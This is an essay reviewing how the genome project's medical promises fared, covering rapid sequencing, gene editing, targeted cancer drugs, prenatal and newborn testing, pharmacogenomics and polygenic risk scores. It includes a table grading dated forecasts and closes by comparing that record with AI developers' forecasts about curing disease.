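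Rapid sequencing had spread widely by the mid-2020s. *Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children* lists 35 major sequencing studies from 12 countries, published between 2018 and 2024. The NHS offers a rapid test that diagnoses about 38 to 40 percent of the acutely ill patients tested and usually gives preliminary results within two weeks (Birmingham Women's and Children's NHS Foundation Trust's *R14 FAQs*). But hospitals don't always use rapid sequencing when they have it. *Quality improvement initiative to optimize use of rapid genomic sequencing* reports that at one US unit for the sickest newborns, only 37 percent of eligible infants had the test before a campaign to improve its use, and 54 percent had it afterwards. The share of tested infants who received a diagnosis stayed at about a third, so the unit was not simply testing babies who didn't need it.

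### Gene editing, down to a single patient

Casgevy, the gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, works very well, but few people have received it. At the time of its US approval, 29 of the 31 trial patients with long enough follow-up had gone at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The treatment has a US list price of $2.2 million and requires chemotherapy and weeks in hospital. By autumn 2025, only a few dozen people outside the trials had received the edited cells, though about 100,000 Americans have the disease.

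In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia went further by making a treatment for one child. KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with two faulty copies of the gene CPS1, so his liver could not clear ammonia from his blood. About half of babies with a severe form of the disease die early. Jesse Gelsinger, who died in the same city in 1999, had a related disorder. *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (Musunuru et al., 2025), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes KJ's treatment.

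The team chose a base editor, a version of CRISPR that changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. They designed it to correct one of KJ's two mutations, tested it in cells, mice and monkeys, and packed its genetic instructions into tiny fat particles that travel to the liver. This took about six months. The FDA gave permission within a week of the application, and KJ had his first infusion in February 2025 and two more by April.

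He could then eat more protein and needed half as much of the medicine that removes ammonia. He went home in June. Nobody knows how many of his liver cells carry the correction, because a biopsy would have been too dangerous. A single patient without a control can't show how well the method works in general, and the published follow-up lasted only a few weeks. But his disease has a predictable course, and babies as ill as he was don't normally improve this way.

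A drug made for one person can't be tested in a conventional trial. In November 2025, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then FDA leaders, set out a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such treatments in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The developer must identify the specific molecular fault, aim the treatment at it, know how the disease progresses untreated, confirm that the drug or gene editor hit its target, and show that patients improve. After success in several consecutive patients, each treated with a different custom version, the developer could get a licence for the method and would keep collecting safety data. The FDA followed with draft guidance in February 2026. The pathway removes some of the cost of treating very rare mutations one at a time, but it doesn't help gene editors reach organs such as the brain. So far, doctors can deliver them reliably to only a few tissues, chiefly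 the liver and blood cells.

### Cancer drugs matched to mutations

*Estimation of the Percentage of US Patients With Cancer Who Benefit From Genome-Driven Oncology* (Marquart, Chen and Prasad, 2018) is the most-quoted estimate of how many cancer patients genomic medicine has helped. For each drug that the FDA had approved for tumours with a particular genetic change, the estimate multiplies the number of Americans with advanced cancer who had that change by the share of patients whose tumours shrank in the drug's trials. By this method, 8.3 percent of patients were eligible for such a drug in 2018, and the share who benefited rose from 0.7 percent in 2006 to 4.9 percent in 2018.

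An update by Haslam, Kim and Prasad (2021) estimated that 13.6 percent of patients were eligible in 2020 and that 7.0 percent responded. Suehnholz and colleagues (2024) got a much higher figure by counting tumours with a genetic marker that predicts response to a standard drug. Of 47,271 tumours sequenced at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, 8.9 percent had such a marker for the drugs available in 2017 and 31.6 percent for those available in 2022. The two estimates are closer than they look, because a marker does not guarantee that the drug will work and a specialist hospital's patients are unusual.

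The 4.9 percent figure may be too high, because a tumour can shrink without the patient living longer. It may also be too low, because the researchers used the number of cancer deaths in place of the number of patients with advanced disease, which gives little weight to cancers that people now survive. Chronic myelogenous leukaemia is the best example. About 83 percent of the patients who started on imatinib (the former STI-571) in its main trial were still alive after ten years.

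Drugs that target a specific mutation can greatly help the patients who have it. About one lung cancer in 25 has a rearranged ALK gene, a mutation that Japanese researchers discovered in 2007. The first drug for it reached the US market four years later. In the CROWN trial of 296 patients, 60 percent of those who took a newer drug, lorlatinib, were alive after five years with no growth in their cancer, compared with 8 percent of those who took the first drug.

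Matching drugs to mutations works far less well outside the proven pairs. In the French SHIVA trial (2015), researchers randomly gave 195 patients either a drug chosen for their tumour's mutations, outside its approved use, or the treatment their doctor would usually choose. The cancers grew again after a median of 2.3 months with matching and 2.0 months without, a difference that chance could easily produce. A mutation that drives one type of cancer may do little in another, a doubt Dulbecco had raised about a general cure in 1986.

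### Tests in pregnancy and at birth

The most widely used success of cheap sequencing is probably a blood test for pregnant women. Fragments of DNA from the placenta circulate in the mother's blood. A laboratory reads millions of fragments, matches each one to the human genome sequence, and counts how many come from each chromosome. A slight excess from chromosome 21 suggests that the fetus has Down syndrome. US companies began selling the test in 2011.

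Norton and colleagues (2015) compared it with standard screening, which combines an ultrasound scan with measurements of proteins in the blood, in 15,841 pregnancies. Both tests were done on the same women:

| | DNA blood test | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Down syndrome pregnancies detected, of 38 | 38 | 30 |
| False alarms | 9 | 854 |
| Chance that a positive result is correct | 81% | 3% |

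Each false alarm can lead to amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, at a small risk of miscarriage. In 2020 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommended that doctors offer the DNA test to all pregnant patients, regardless of age. The test detects extra chromosomes but doesn't treat anything, so its benefits are information and safer pregnancies. It is also unreliable when companies use it to look for rarer conditions. A *New York Times* investigation in January 2022 found that positive results for several very rare missing pieces of DNA were wrong about 85 percent of the time, and the FDA warned that some women had ended pregnancies without a confirming test.

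Programmes to sequence healthy newborns are at an earlier stage. Hospitals in rich countries already prick babies' heels to test for a few dozen treatable diseases, mostly by measuring chemicals in the blood. In New York, the GUARDIAN study looks for 156 treatable conditions in the baby's DNA, and parents can add 99 disorders that cause seizures. Ziegler and colleagues (2024) reported in JAMA on the first 4,000 babies. About 72 percent of the families approached agreed to take part, and 3.7 percent of the babies tested positive.

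Columbia University, which leads the study, counted 120 babies with confirmed conditions. Standard screening had found only ten of them. Most of the 120 had G6PD deficiency, a common and usually mild disorder managed by avoiding certain foods and medicines. Only about one in a hundred babies in the study had anything more serious. One of these had a severe immune deficiency that the heel-prick test had missed, and received a bone marrow transplant.

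England's Generation Study began recruiting in 2024 and aims to sequence the genomes of 100,000 newborns to look for more than 200 conditions. In June 2025, before the study could show whether sequencing improves children's health, the British government said it wanted to offer it to every newborn in England within ten years. The study has no randomised comparison group. The hard cases will be babies who have a disease variant but never fall ill, as can happen with haemochromatosis.

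### Choosing a drug by genotype

Genes affect how quickly people break down medicines, and using genetic tests to guide prescribing seemed the easiest way to bring genetics into everyday care. The blood thinner warfarin was the obvious test case because the right dose varies greatly between patients, and too little lets clots form while too much causes bleeding. Variants in two genes explain much of the variation in dose.

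In November 2013 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two trials of using patients' genotypes to set their warfarin dose, with conflicting results. Both measured how much of the time patients' blood clotting stayed in the safe range. In the European trial, EU-PACT, which had 455 patients, the figure over the first 12 weeks was 67.4 percent with genotyping and 60.3 percent without. In the American trial, COAG, which had 1,015 patients, the figures over four weeks were 45.2 and 45.4 percent. Black patients, who made up 27 percent of the American trial, did worse with genotyping.

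Differences between the comparison groups probably explain much of the conflict. The European doctors without genetic information started most patients on a standard dose. The Americans used a formula that accounted for age, weight and other drugs, and genotyping did not improve on it. The American test also left out variants important in people of African ancestry. A third trial, GIFT (2017), did find fewer complications in older patients after hip or knee surgery, 10.8 percent against 14.7 percent, mainly because fewer had dangerously thin blood. By then many doctors were moving to newer blood thinners that don't need such careful dosing.

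The PREPARE trial, published in the *Lancet* in 2023, was much broader. Swen and colleagues enrolled 6,944 patients in seven European countries who were starting any of several dozen drugs. Each country tested patients for variants in 12 genes during one period and provided ordinary care during another. Among patients whose test results indicated a different drug or dose, 21.0 percent had a significant side effect with testing and 27.7 percent without it, which headlines reported as a 30 percent reduction.

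The trial's numbers cast doubt on that reading. Subtracting these patients from the totals leaves those whose genes gave no reason to change treatment, so they should have been treated the same way in both groups. Their rates were 21.7 percent with testing and 28.8 percent without, almost the same gap. Patients and doctors knew who had been tested, which may have changed how they reported or interpreted symptoms. Some of the benefit may be real, but PREPARE's results can't be used to separate it from the effect of that knowledge.

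The evidence for genetic testing is excellent when a single variant has a large effect on a patient's response to a drug. About 5 to 8 percent of people who take the HIV drug abacavir develop a potentially fatal reaction, and nearly all patients with a confirmed reaction carry a variant called HLA-B*57:01. Mallal and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 1,956 patients to testing or ordinary care. Confirmed reactions occurred in 2.7 percent of patients under ordinary care and in none of those tested first. Testing before prescribing abacavir is now standard, and many European hospitals also test for variants that make a common group of chemotherapy drugs toxic. But most prescriptions in 2026 still involve no genetic test.

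### Risk tests for healthy people

In November 2007, 23andMe and deCODE began selling the public DNA tests for common diseases for just under $1,000. In 2010, the year of Collins's deadline, the US Government Accountability Office sent the same people's DNA to four companies that sold such tests. One man was told that his risk of prostate cancer and high blood pressure was below average, average or above average, depending on the company. In 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop selling its health reports until it could show they were accurate.

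Polygenic scores have improved since then, and researchers have begun to test them in clinics. In the MI-GENES trial (Kullo and colleagues, 2016), 203 people learned their risk of heart disease, and for half of them the estimate included a genetic score. Six months later, those given the genetic score had lower LDL cholesterol than the others, 96.5 against 105.9 milligrams per decilitre. More of them had started taking statins, but the two groups did not differ in diet or exercise. So the score worked mainly through the doctor's prescription rather than the patient's willpower, on which Collins's story of John depended.

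BARCODE1, a British study published in 2025, used a score of inherited risk to pick men for prostate cancer screening. Of 6,393 men who gave saliva, the researchers invited the tenth with the highest scores for a scan and a biopsy. They found cancer in 187 of the 468 who came, including 103 with a grade that doctors usually consider treating. The usual combination of a blood test and a scan would have missed about 72 percent of those 103. But many older men have prostate cancers that would never harm them, and the study could not show that finding the cancers early saves lives.

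The WISDOM trial, which reported in December 2025, randomly assigned about 28,000 American women to yearly mammograms or to a schedule based on their risk, which was estimated partly from a polygenic score. Advanced cancers were no more common among women on the risk-based schedule. These women also had no fewer biopsies, although one aim was to reduce them. A risk-based schedule therefore looks safe, but WISDOM can't show how much the polygenic score contributed, because the risk estimates also used age, family history and tests for single genes.

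Those single-gene tests may do more for healthy people than the scores. In Nevada, Grzymski and colleagues (2020) tested almost 27,000 volunteers for variants that cause inherited breast or bowel cancer or very high cholesterol. About one in 75 had such a variant, and about 90 percent of those carriers had not known it. Doctors can offer carriers early scans, surgery or statins. The tests are valuable, but they can't change the health of a whole population very much because the other 74 people learn nothing useful.

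### The dated promises, marked

Almost all of the promises with target dates were about common diseases and ordinary patients, while most of the proven benefit has gone to people with rare diseases or particular cancers. "Unmet" in the table therefore means that the promise failed for the people it was about. The test in pregnancy does not count toward these verdicts because it fulfills none of the promises.

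A promise counts as met if what the forecaster described existed by the deadline, even if it did patients little good. It counts as "partly met" if a substantial minority of the patients concerned had what was promised by the deadline, or if one part of the promise came true. Dulbecco's five-year estimate for sequencing the genome is omitted because he made it conditional on much faster machines. No promise is rated "met late" because none that missed its deadline had come fully true by 2026.

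| Promise | Deadline | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, then full human sequence (Collins, 1999) | Spring 2000; 2003 | Met on time | Draft announced in June 2000, and the sequence declared complete in April 2003 with 92% covered |
| First genes for some of the most common illnesses (Collins and colleagues, about 2000) | 2005–2007 | Met on time | Genome-wide studies found them from 2005, though most had weak effects |
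| Genetic profiles for most people and dramatically better care (McGinnis, about 1988) | 2000 | Unmet | No such profile existed in 2000, and most people still have none |
| Wide use of predictive tests in healthy people (Bell, 1998) | 2008 | Unmet | Companies had only just begun to sell them |
| Risk tests and gene-matched preventive drugs in primary care (Collins, 1999) | 2010 | Unmet | The variants predict too little, and polygenic scores are still mostly in trials |
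| Potential to offer anyone a test for inherited risk of common illnesses (Collins, June 2000) | 2010 | Met on time | On sale from 2007, but companies gave contradictory results |
| "Complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" (Collins, June 2000) | 2015–2020 | Unmet | Treatment changed greatly for some cancers and single-gene diseases, but little for mental illness and most common diseases |
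| Prediction of disease risk and drug response in mainstream medicine, with designer drugs soon after (Collins and McKusick, 2001) | About 2011 | Partly met | Designer drugs arrived for some cancers; genetic tests guided only a few drugs, and risk prediction stayed outside routine care |
| Drug choice by genetic test for many drugs (Collins and colleagues, about 2000) | 2020 | Partly met | Routine for abacavir and many cancer drugs, rare elsewhere |
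| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness (same) | 2020 | Unmet | The clearest success for a common condition, PCSK9 antibodies, treats high cholesterol |
| Molecular fingerprint of every tumour to guide treatment (same) | 2020 | Partly met | Common in several advanced cancers, but only 13.6% of US patients with advanced cancer were eligible for a matched drug |
| Average lifespan of 90 years (Collins) | 2030 | Not yet due, almost certain to be unmet | US life expectancy was 79.0 years in 2024, about two years more than in 2000 |

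## How biologists judged the record, 2010–2026

Collins had set his imaginary consultation in 2010, also the tenth anniversary of the White House ceremony, so journals and newspapers reviewed the promises that year. Most of the biologists who took part agreed that the sequence had changed research a great deal but patient care very little. They disagreed about whether the promises had been wrong or merely early, and about who had made them.

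### The tenth anniversary

On 1 April 2010 *Nature*, which had published the consortium's draft, ran an editorial, *The human genome at ten* (2010), asking whether human health had benefited. The editorial reported that Collins and Venter, in separate articles in the same issue, had both answered "not much". There were new drugs for a few cancers and rare inherited disorders, but the complexity of biology had disappointed early hopes that many more would soon follow. The editors wanted researchers to pursue treatments as intensely as they had pursued the sequence, and suggested a prize for the next genetics-based cancer drug to go from basic data to approval within ten years. They admitted that progress towards a therapy has no measure as clear as the number of DNA letters read per day, but still set a new deadline, writing that after another ten years the story should include "equally astounding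 applications to human health".

*Nature* also polled more than 1,000 life scientists. Declan Butler's *Human genome at ten* reported that nearly 60 percent thought human genome sequences had significantly benefited basic biology, while only about 20 percent thought the same of clinical medicine. Almost half said the benefits had been oversold before 2000. More than a third expected genetically personalised medicine to take another 10 to 20 years to become commonplace, and over a quarter expected it to take longer. Most respondents came through the journal's print edition and website, so the poll is only a rough guide to opinion. But 90 percent said their own research had gained from the sequence, so most of those who complained of overselling had benefited themselves.

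Venter was blunter in an interview with *Der Spiegel* that July. Asked whether the project had brought very little medical benefit so far, he replied, "Close to zero to put it precisely." He said the genome had taught doctors nothing except probabilities, according to Medical Museion's *Venter's dismissal of the medical implications of genomics*. Freethought Blogs' *Excellent interview with Craig Venter* (2010) quotes him as saying that he could not even be certain of his eye colour from his own published genome. He did agree that the project had produced new knowledge. When Newsweek asked his old rival Francis Collins about Venter's verdict in *Dr. Francis Collins*, Collins answered that there had been a substantial list of medical advances, but mostly for rare conditions, so they had not directly affected most people's care.

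It was debatable how many successes belonged on that list. Harold Varmus, a former NIH director, wrote that only a handful of major changes had entered routine medical practice and that most of them came from discoveries made before the genome was sequenced. Imatinib, one of the cancer drugs that Collins named as a success in 2010, had already shown dramatic results in patients when the consortium published its draft genome.

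Wade (2010) wrote in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, a front-page *New York Times* article in June, that the search for the genetic causes of common illnesses was "almost back to square one". His main example was a test of 101 variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease. The variants did not help predict which of 19,000 women would develop it over 12 years, and asking about family history worked better. WBUR's *Promises, Promises* (2010) repeated the example.

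The article infuriated Eric Lander, one of the project's leaders. "I'd like to see a quote where I ever hyped it," he said in MIT Technology Review's *The Human Genome, a Decade Later* (2010). He had always said the work would help "our children's children", and he pointed out that it took 60 years to get from the germ theory of disease to life-saving antibiotics. On that schedule, the genome would transform medicine around 2060. Lander may well have been careful, but his caution doesn't excuse the field's promises, which most people had heard from Clinton and Collins.

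Geneticists were also arguing about whether they had been wrong to look for the causes of disease in common variants. Stephen Hall described the split in *Revolution Postponed* (*Scientific American*, October 2010). Lander thought the search was working and had barely begun. Walter Bodmer, one of the first people to propose the genome project, called the strategy "scientifically wrong", and Mary-Claire King and Jon McClellan argued that the vast majority of common variants had no established relevance to disease. David Botstein of Princeton called the HapMap, a $138 million catalogue of common variation, a "magnificent failure", but added that somebody had to try it.

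The critics were right that these variants predicted little and that their biology was hard to work out. Optimists had expected medical benefits too soon, but many of the critics were also wrong about why patients had gained little by 2010. They expected rare variants to explain common diseases, and later heritability studies found that common variants contribute much more. Minikel and colleagues also found that drug targets with GWAS support succeed more often.

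### Collins marks his own forecasts

Collins's article in the April issue of *Nature*, *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010), includes a list of six forecasts for 2010 that he had made ten years earlier and kept in a PowerPoint file:

- predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions
- ways to reduce the risk for several of those conditions
- many primary-care providers beginning to practise genetic medicine
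- wide availability of genetic testing of embryos before implantation, with fierce debate about its limits
- a US ban on genetic discrimination
- unequal access to genetic medicine, especially in the developing world

He thought it fair to say that all six had come true, "with some caveats".

The forecasts on the list were fairly easy to meet. A test can be available without giving a patient useful information, and Collins acknowledged in the same article that the ability to make meaningful predictions was "still quite limited". The ban on discrimination required an act of Congress, not a medical advance, and the last forecast was of a bad outcome. The third forecast comes closest to a claim about ordinary care, and it is the hardest to reconcile with his admission that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". He did not assess John's consultation,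 which he had set in the same year.

Collins defended the larger promise with what he called the First Law of Technology, that people invariably overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate its long-term ones. In citing it, he conceded the critics' point that the short-term effects had been overestimated. The long-term claim may prove true of the genome, but it sets no date, so continued delay can't count as evidence against it.

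In June 2000, Collins expected a complete transformation of treatment in 15 or 20 years. In 2010, he said that most of the revolution lay ahead "in the next 10 to 20 years", according to HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10*. The far end of his forecast had moved from 2020 to 2030. In another anniversary article, *A genome story*, he hoped for a growing list of health benefits over "one or two decades—or however long it takes".

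He also told Reuters in *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010) that many early predictions had been prematurely hyped, and in *Nature* he praised Clinton for making his predictions without a timetable. But he went on making dated forecasts, and he could be too optimistic about sequencing technology as well as its effects. He expected the cost of a genome to fall below $1,000 within three to five years, but NHGRI estimated that it was still about four times that in early 2015.

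### The case against genomic medicine

The most careful early criticism was *Deflating the Genomic Bubble* (Evans, Meslin, Marteau and Caulfield, 2011), which a geneticist, an ethicist, a psychologist and a health law specialist published in *Science* in February 2011. Theresa Marteau, the psychologist, and Holtzman had already doubted in 2000 that genetics would revolutionize medicine. The four called recent progress in genomics breathtaking and expected it to reveal how diseases work, but they thought the claims about near-term uses were often unrealistic.

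Some of their objections would hold even if genetic tests became more accurate. Common diseases threaten nearly everyone, so a measure that lowers the risk of heart disease is worth recommending to everyone, whatever their genes. For a rare disease, the difference in risk may be too small to matter. About one American in 1,000 develops Crohn's disease, and a patient can do little with the news that their own risk is one in 500 or one in 2,000. They also noticed that using genetic results to frighten people into better habits could backfire, because for everyone who learns that their risk is above average, somebody else learns that it is below average. If genetic information did change behaviour strongly, some of the people with below-average risk might carry on smoking.

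Evans and his co-authors blamed the hype on researchers, who gain funding, jobs and fame from strong claims, on governments, which treat biomedical research largely as a source of economic growth, on companies that want to sell tests, and on the press, which raises hopes further. Their main practical complaint was about money. Worldwide spending on genomics was approaching $3 billion a year, and two US agencies spent far more on it than on research into behaviour, although smoking, inactivity and overeating cause much of the early death in rich countries. They conceded that nobody knew much about how to change such habits across a whole population. That is a reason to study the question, but the neglected research might have disappointed people too.

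They were not calling for the end of genome research. UNC Lineberger's *Promise of genomics research needs a realistic view* (2011) quotes Evans as fearing a backlash that would hurt his field. The four authors expected the nearest benefits to come from diagnosing single-gene diseases, informing couples who might have an affected child, screening newborns, and testing patients before prescribing a few carefully chosen drugs. These uses, along with some cancer drugs, made up most of the proven gains by 2026.

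Joyner and Paneth were more critical eight years later. They rejected Collins's story of John and his lung cancer test, extended the argument to gene therapy, drug development and cancer, and concluded that the basic assumptions of precision medicine (medicine fitted to each patient's genes) were unsound. Genetic tests often predict disease no better than family history, neighbourhood, or what a doctor can learn from "a tape measure and a bathroom scale". They contrasted the weak results of fitting drugs to genes with trials of a single pill, the same for every patient, that contains aspirin, a statin and a blood pressure drug and helps prevent heart disease.

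Joyner and Paneth also argued that the country had neglected other research in favor of genomics. They listed obesity, mental illness, the opiate epidemic, pollution and preparation for the next influenza pandemic as neglected subjects, while genomics offered "promises and more promises". This is plausible, since research budgets are limited, but they did not estimate how much money had shifted to genomics or what it would have achieved elsewhere.

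Their verdict was too sweeping in places. They wrote that the genome project had not affected the population's life expectancy, but a cure for a rare disease could transform thousands of lives without changing average life expectancy. They said that trials of genetic dosing for warfarin had shown no benefit, although two of the three main trials had found some. In January 2019 they described the effects of the new cystic fibrosis drugs as modest, months before the much more effective Trikafta was approved. Their broad claim about common diseases has held up better.

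Ari Berkowitz, a biology professor at the University of Oklahoma, made a similar case to the general public in *Why sequencing the human genome failed to produce big breakthroughs in disease* (The Conversation, 2020). He recalled a journalist's 1996 scenario for medicine in 2020, in which an emergency doctor finds a card in a disoriented patient's wallet, looks up the patient's genome, and sends him for gene therapy. Nobody carried such a card in 2020, and Berkowitz blamed the complexity of common diseases rather than slow technology. He hoped that a more accurate understanding of disease would protect patients from false promises.

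The historian of medicine Nathaniel Comfort thought that such false promises were much older than the genome project. In a 2016 essay that Scroll.in republished, he described a 1940 newspaper profile of the physician Madge Macklin, which predicted that doctors would soon tell patients "what diseases they are about to have" and start treatment before the first symptom. Textbooks at the time said that genes were made of protein and that people had 48 chromosomes (they have 46). In 1912 Harvey Jordan, later dean of the University of Virginia's medical school, had written that medicine was "fast becoming a science of the prevention of weakness". In 2011 the biologist Leroy Hood predicted that medicine would become proactive within another decade.

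Comfort found the same confidence in promises about cancer. In 2003 the head of the National Cancer Institute set a goal of ending suffering and death from the disease by 2015. In 2016 Microsoft announced a project to cure it by 2026. Comfort attributed such claims partly to the sense of power that follows any major advance, and partly to profit and competition for attention in the news. His examples suggest that scientists will promise prevention whatever they know about genes, so the promise is weak evidence that prevention is near. But his essay doesn't show how often medical promises come true, because he collected failures and did not count the promises that were kept.

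### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the genome project say that it transformed biology, but they seldom claim that it transformed medicine on time. The cancer researcher Bert Vogelstein told Hall that the project had "radically changed the way we do science". In *The human genome 10 years on*, the biologist Matthew Cobb (2010) found the genome much more complicated than many people had expected, but still described an astonishing revolution in science.

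In 2010, Collins again used the cystic fibrosis gene to measure progress. Finding it had cost an estimated $50 million, he wrote, and a good graduate student could now do it in a few days. Lander counted nearly 3,000 single-gene causes of disease known by then. Many rare-disease diagnoses now depend on those discoveries, and even Joyner and Paneth accepted that sequencing had improved the assessment of many patients with these diseases.

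This is a good answer to the claim that the money was wasted. It doesn't answer the charge that the public was misled, since Clinton had promised to revolutionize the treatment of most human diseases, not the way biologists work. The Nobel laureate Sydney Brenner also doubted that the new methods were wholly good for biology. He complained that genomics had "corrupted us" by encouraging biologists to believe that an explanation would emerge once they had enough data, and he wanted researchers to start from the cell.

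By the twentieth anniversaries, the two sides had moved closer together. In *20 years after the human genome was first sequenced, dangerous gene myths abound* (*Guardian*, 2021), Ball credited the project with huge potential benefits for medicine but complained of a "blizzard of misleading rhetoric" around it. MIT Biology's *The Human Genome Project Turns 20* likewise called some expectations probably "too lofty".

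### Who exaggerated?

Timothy Caulfield, who co-wrote the 2011 article in *Science*, had heard scientists blame journalists for medical hype so often that he came to believe them. He and Tania Bubela then tested the claim. Their 2004 paper, *Do the print media "hype" genetic research?*, compared 627 newspaper articles from Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia with the 111 scientific papers they reported. Coders with scientific training looked for technical errors and exaggerated claims. They found no exaggeration in 63 percent of the articles, slight exaggeration in 26 percent, and moderate or high exaggeration in 11 percent. In The Scientist's *The media monitor*, Caulfield said he was "genuinely surprised".

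The method measures only how faithfully a newspaper article reports a paper, so if a scientist overstates what a gene will do for patients and a reporter repeats it accurately, the article counts as unexaggerated. Bubela and Caulfield did find that both papers and articles tended to stress benefits and play down risks, and they suggested that scientists might be subtly hyping their own work, as BioNews' *No evidence of media genohype* reported. They also covered only articles about peer-reviewed papers, which leaves out the boldest promises of 2000, made in speeches and at a press briefing.

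Later research fits this picture, though the results depend on what counts as exaggeration. *Pharmacogenetics and the print media* (2015) examined 96 newspaper articles about fitting drugs to patients' genes. Two-thirds were positive, none was negative, and 29 percent contained an exaggerated claim. That is well above the 11 percent Bubela and Caulfield found, but below the 37 percent their figures give if slight exaggeration counts. A 2014 study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, linked exaggeration in health news to universities' own press releases. Caulfield (2004), in *The Commercialisation of Medical and Scientific Reporting*, pointed to commercial influence on the research itself.

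Newspapers can also mislead by their choice of stories, even if every story is accurate. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (2017) looked at studies linking diseases to many kinds of possible risk factors, not just genes. Among studies that didn't concern lifestyle factors such as diet, newspapers covered 48 of 366 first reports (13.1 percent) but only 45 of 3,718 follow-up studies (1.2 percent). Readers who heard about a promising link would therefore seldom learn whether it held up.

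None of these studies measured how far scientists exaggerated in person, so they don't show how much of the genome hype came from scientists. But they make it hard to put most of the blame on reporters. Richard Cooper and Nigel Paneth argued in *Will Precision Medicine Lead to a Healthier Population?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020) that the genome project's size also contributed to the hype, by encouraging people in the field to see themselves as transforming all of medical research and to promise benefits on the same scale.

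### A sceptic's account

C. Brandon Ogbunu, an evolutionary biologist then at Yale, wrote about the draft genome's reception in a 2021 *Scientific American* essay, *The Human Genome and the Making of a Skeptical Biologist*. When the consortium published the draft in February 2001, he was a student working at the National Cancer Institute, on the NIH campus where the project's American leaders had their offices. The essay recalls months of "scientific evangelism" in which people compared the draft to the moon landing.

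His supervisor, the geneticist Susan Gottesman, barely mentioned it. She was studying how the bacterium *E. coli* controls its genes, and Ogbunu learned from her that details matter at least as much as grand ideas. That autumn, a virologist he calls Interviewer Z, who worked on viruses for delivering gene therapy, interviewed him for graduate and medical school. Z advised him to find a way to "cash in on the human genome craze" and added, almost in a whisper, "This is how we win." Ogbunu asked whether Z planned to move away from those viruses after recent events. He was thinking of Jesse Gelsinger, who was close to his own age and had died in a gene therapy trial two years before.

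Ogbunu became a sceptic before anyone could know how the genome's promises would turn out. He attributes this to his temperament, his politics, his background as a poor Black student raised by a single parent, and a death in which he had already seen a big scientific idea fail. Twenty years later he judged some of that scepticism "poorly founded and misguided". He wrote that genomic technology had irreversibly changed almost every field of biology and had become cheap enough for people who study trout to use. Scientists could track how viruses evolved during an outbreak almost in real time.

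He stood by his other points, that genes interact with one another and with their surroundings in ways nobody had foreseen, and that a supposed gene for a disease often doesn't cause it. He also noted that CRISPR came from patient work on microbes, much like Gottesman's, while Z's pursuit of the big announcement had not worked out as Z hoped. He advises young scientists to ignore fads because nobody knows where the next big discovery will come from. Confident doubters should be as troubled by that uncertainty as confident promoters, as his own change of mind about genomics shows. The essay does not mention AI.

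## How biologists have applied the comparison to AI, 2010–2026

Most of the biologists who judged the genome project's record wrote only about genomics. A few scientists have also cited that record as a reason to doubt AI developers' forecasts about medicine. Other researchers, doctors and drug company executives doubt the same forecasts for other reasons and do not use the genome comparison.

### The forecasts in dispute

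The most detailed forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and previously worked in biology and neuroscience. He predicts that AI will allow biologists to make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. The five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

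Amodei argues that a few new tools and ideas, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, including CRISPR, mRNA vaccines and genome sequencing. The same small group of researchers often makes several such discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of capable AI researchers could pursue many of them at the same time. Amodei guesses that the rate of discovery would rise at least tenfold. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase because experiments on cells and animals take time, and some have to wait for the results of others.

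He expects the results to include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most genetic diseases and most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He also thinks cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95 percent or more. In support, he notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87 percent in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95 percent.

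Amodei sees clinical trials as a smaller obstacle than many drug developers do. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so only a big study can detect the benefit. Regulators cleared the first mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug would fit his timetable. Even elexacaftor, one of the two quickest drugs Brown and colleagues examined, took nearly three years.

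Amodei's essay has many more caveats than the speeches of June 2000. He writes that he had no rigorous method for his list of results and that it "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details". He expects the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of living things, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics to limit what intelligence can achieve. He also concedes that the mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists who moved into biology over the past 30 years did not have the transformative impact people had hoped for.

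He writes that biologists who draw a pessimistic lesson from that history think of AI as a way to analyse data, and analysis cannot make up for poor data. He instead imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, tells people or robots how to carry them out, and invents new methods of measurement. Such an AI would speed up nearly every step in research, whereas cheap sequencing sped up one.

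In July 2026, Amodei told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. On 13 September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, as quoted in Xataka's *Los consejeros delegados de las farmacéuticas no se creen que la IA*. In a video for investors released on 10 November, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

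The date in the video differed little from the essay, which had already mentioned seven to 12 years, or 2031 to 2036, as possible if powerful AI came early. But the essay's deadline depended on when powerful AI arrived, and in it he had predicted only better treatment for heart disease. He was also speaking to a different audience. Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'* reports that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market and planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion.

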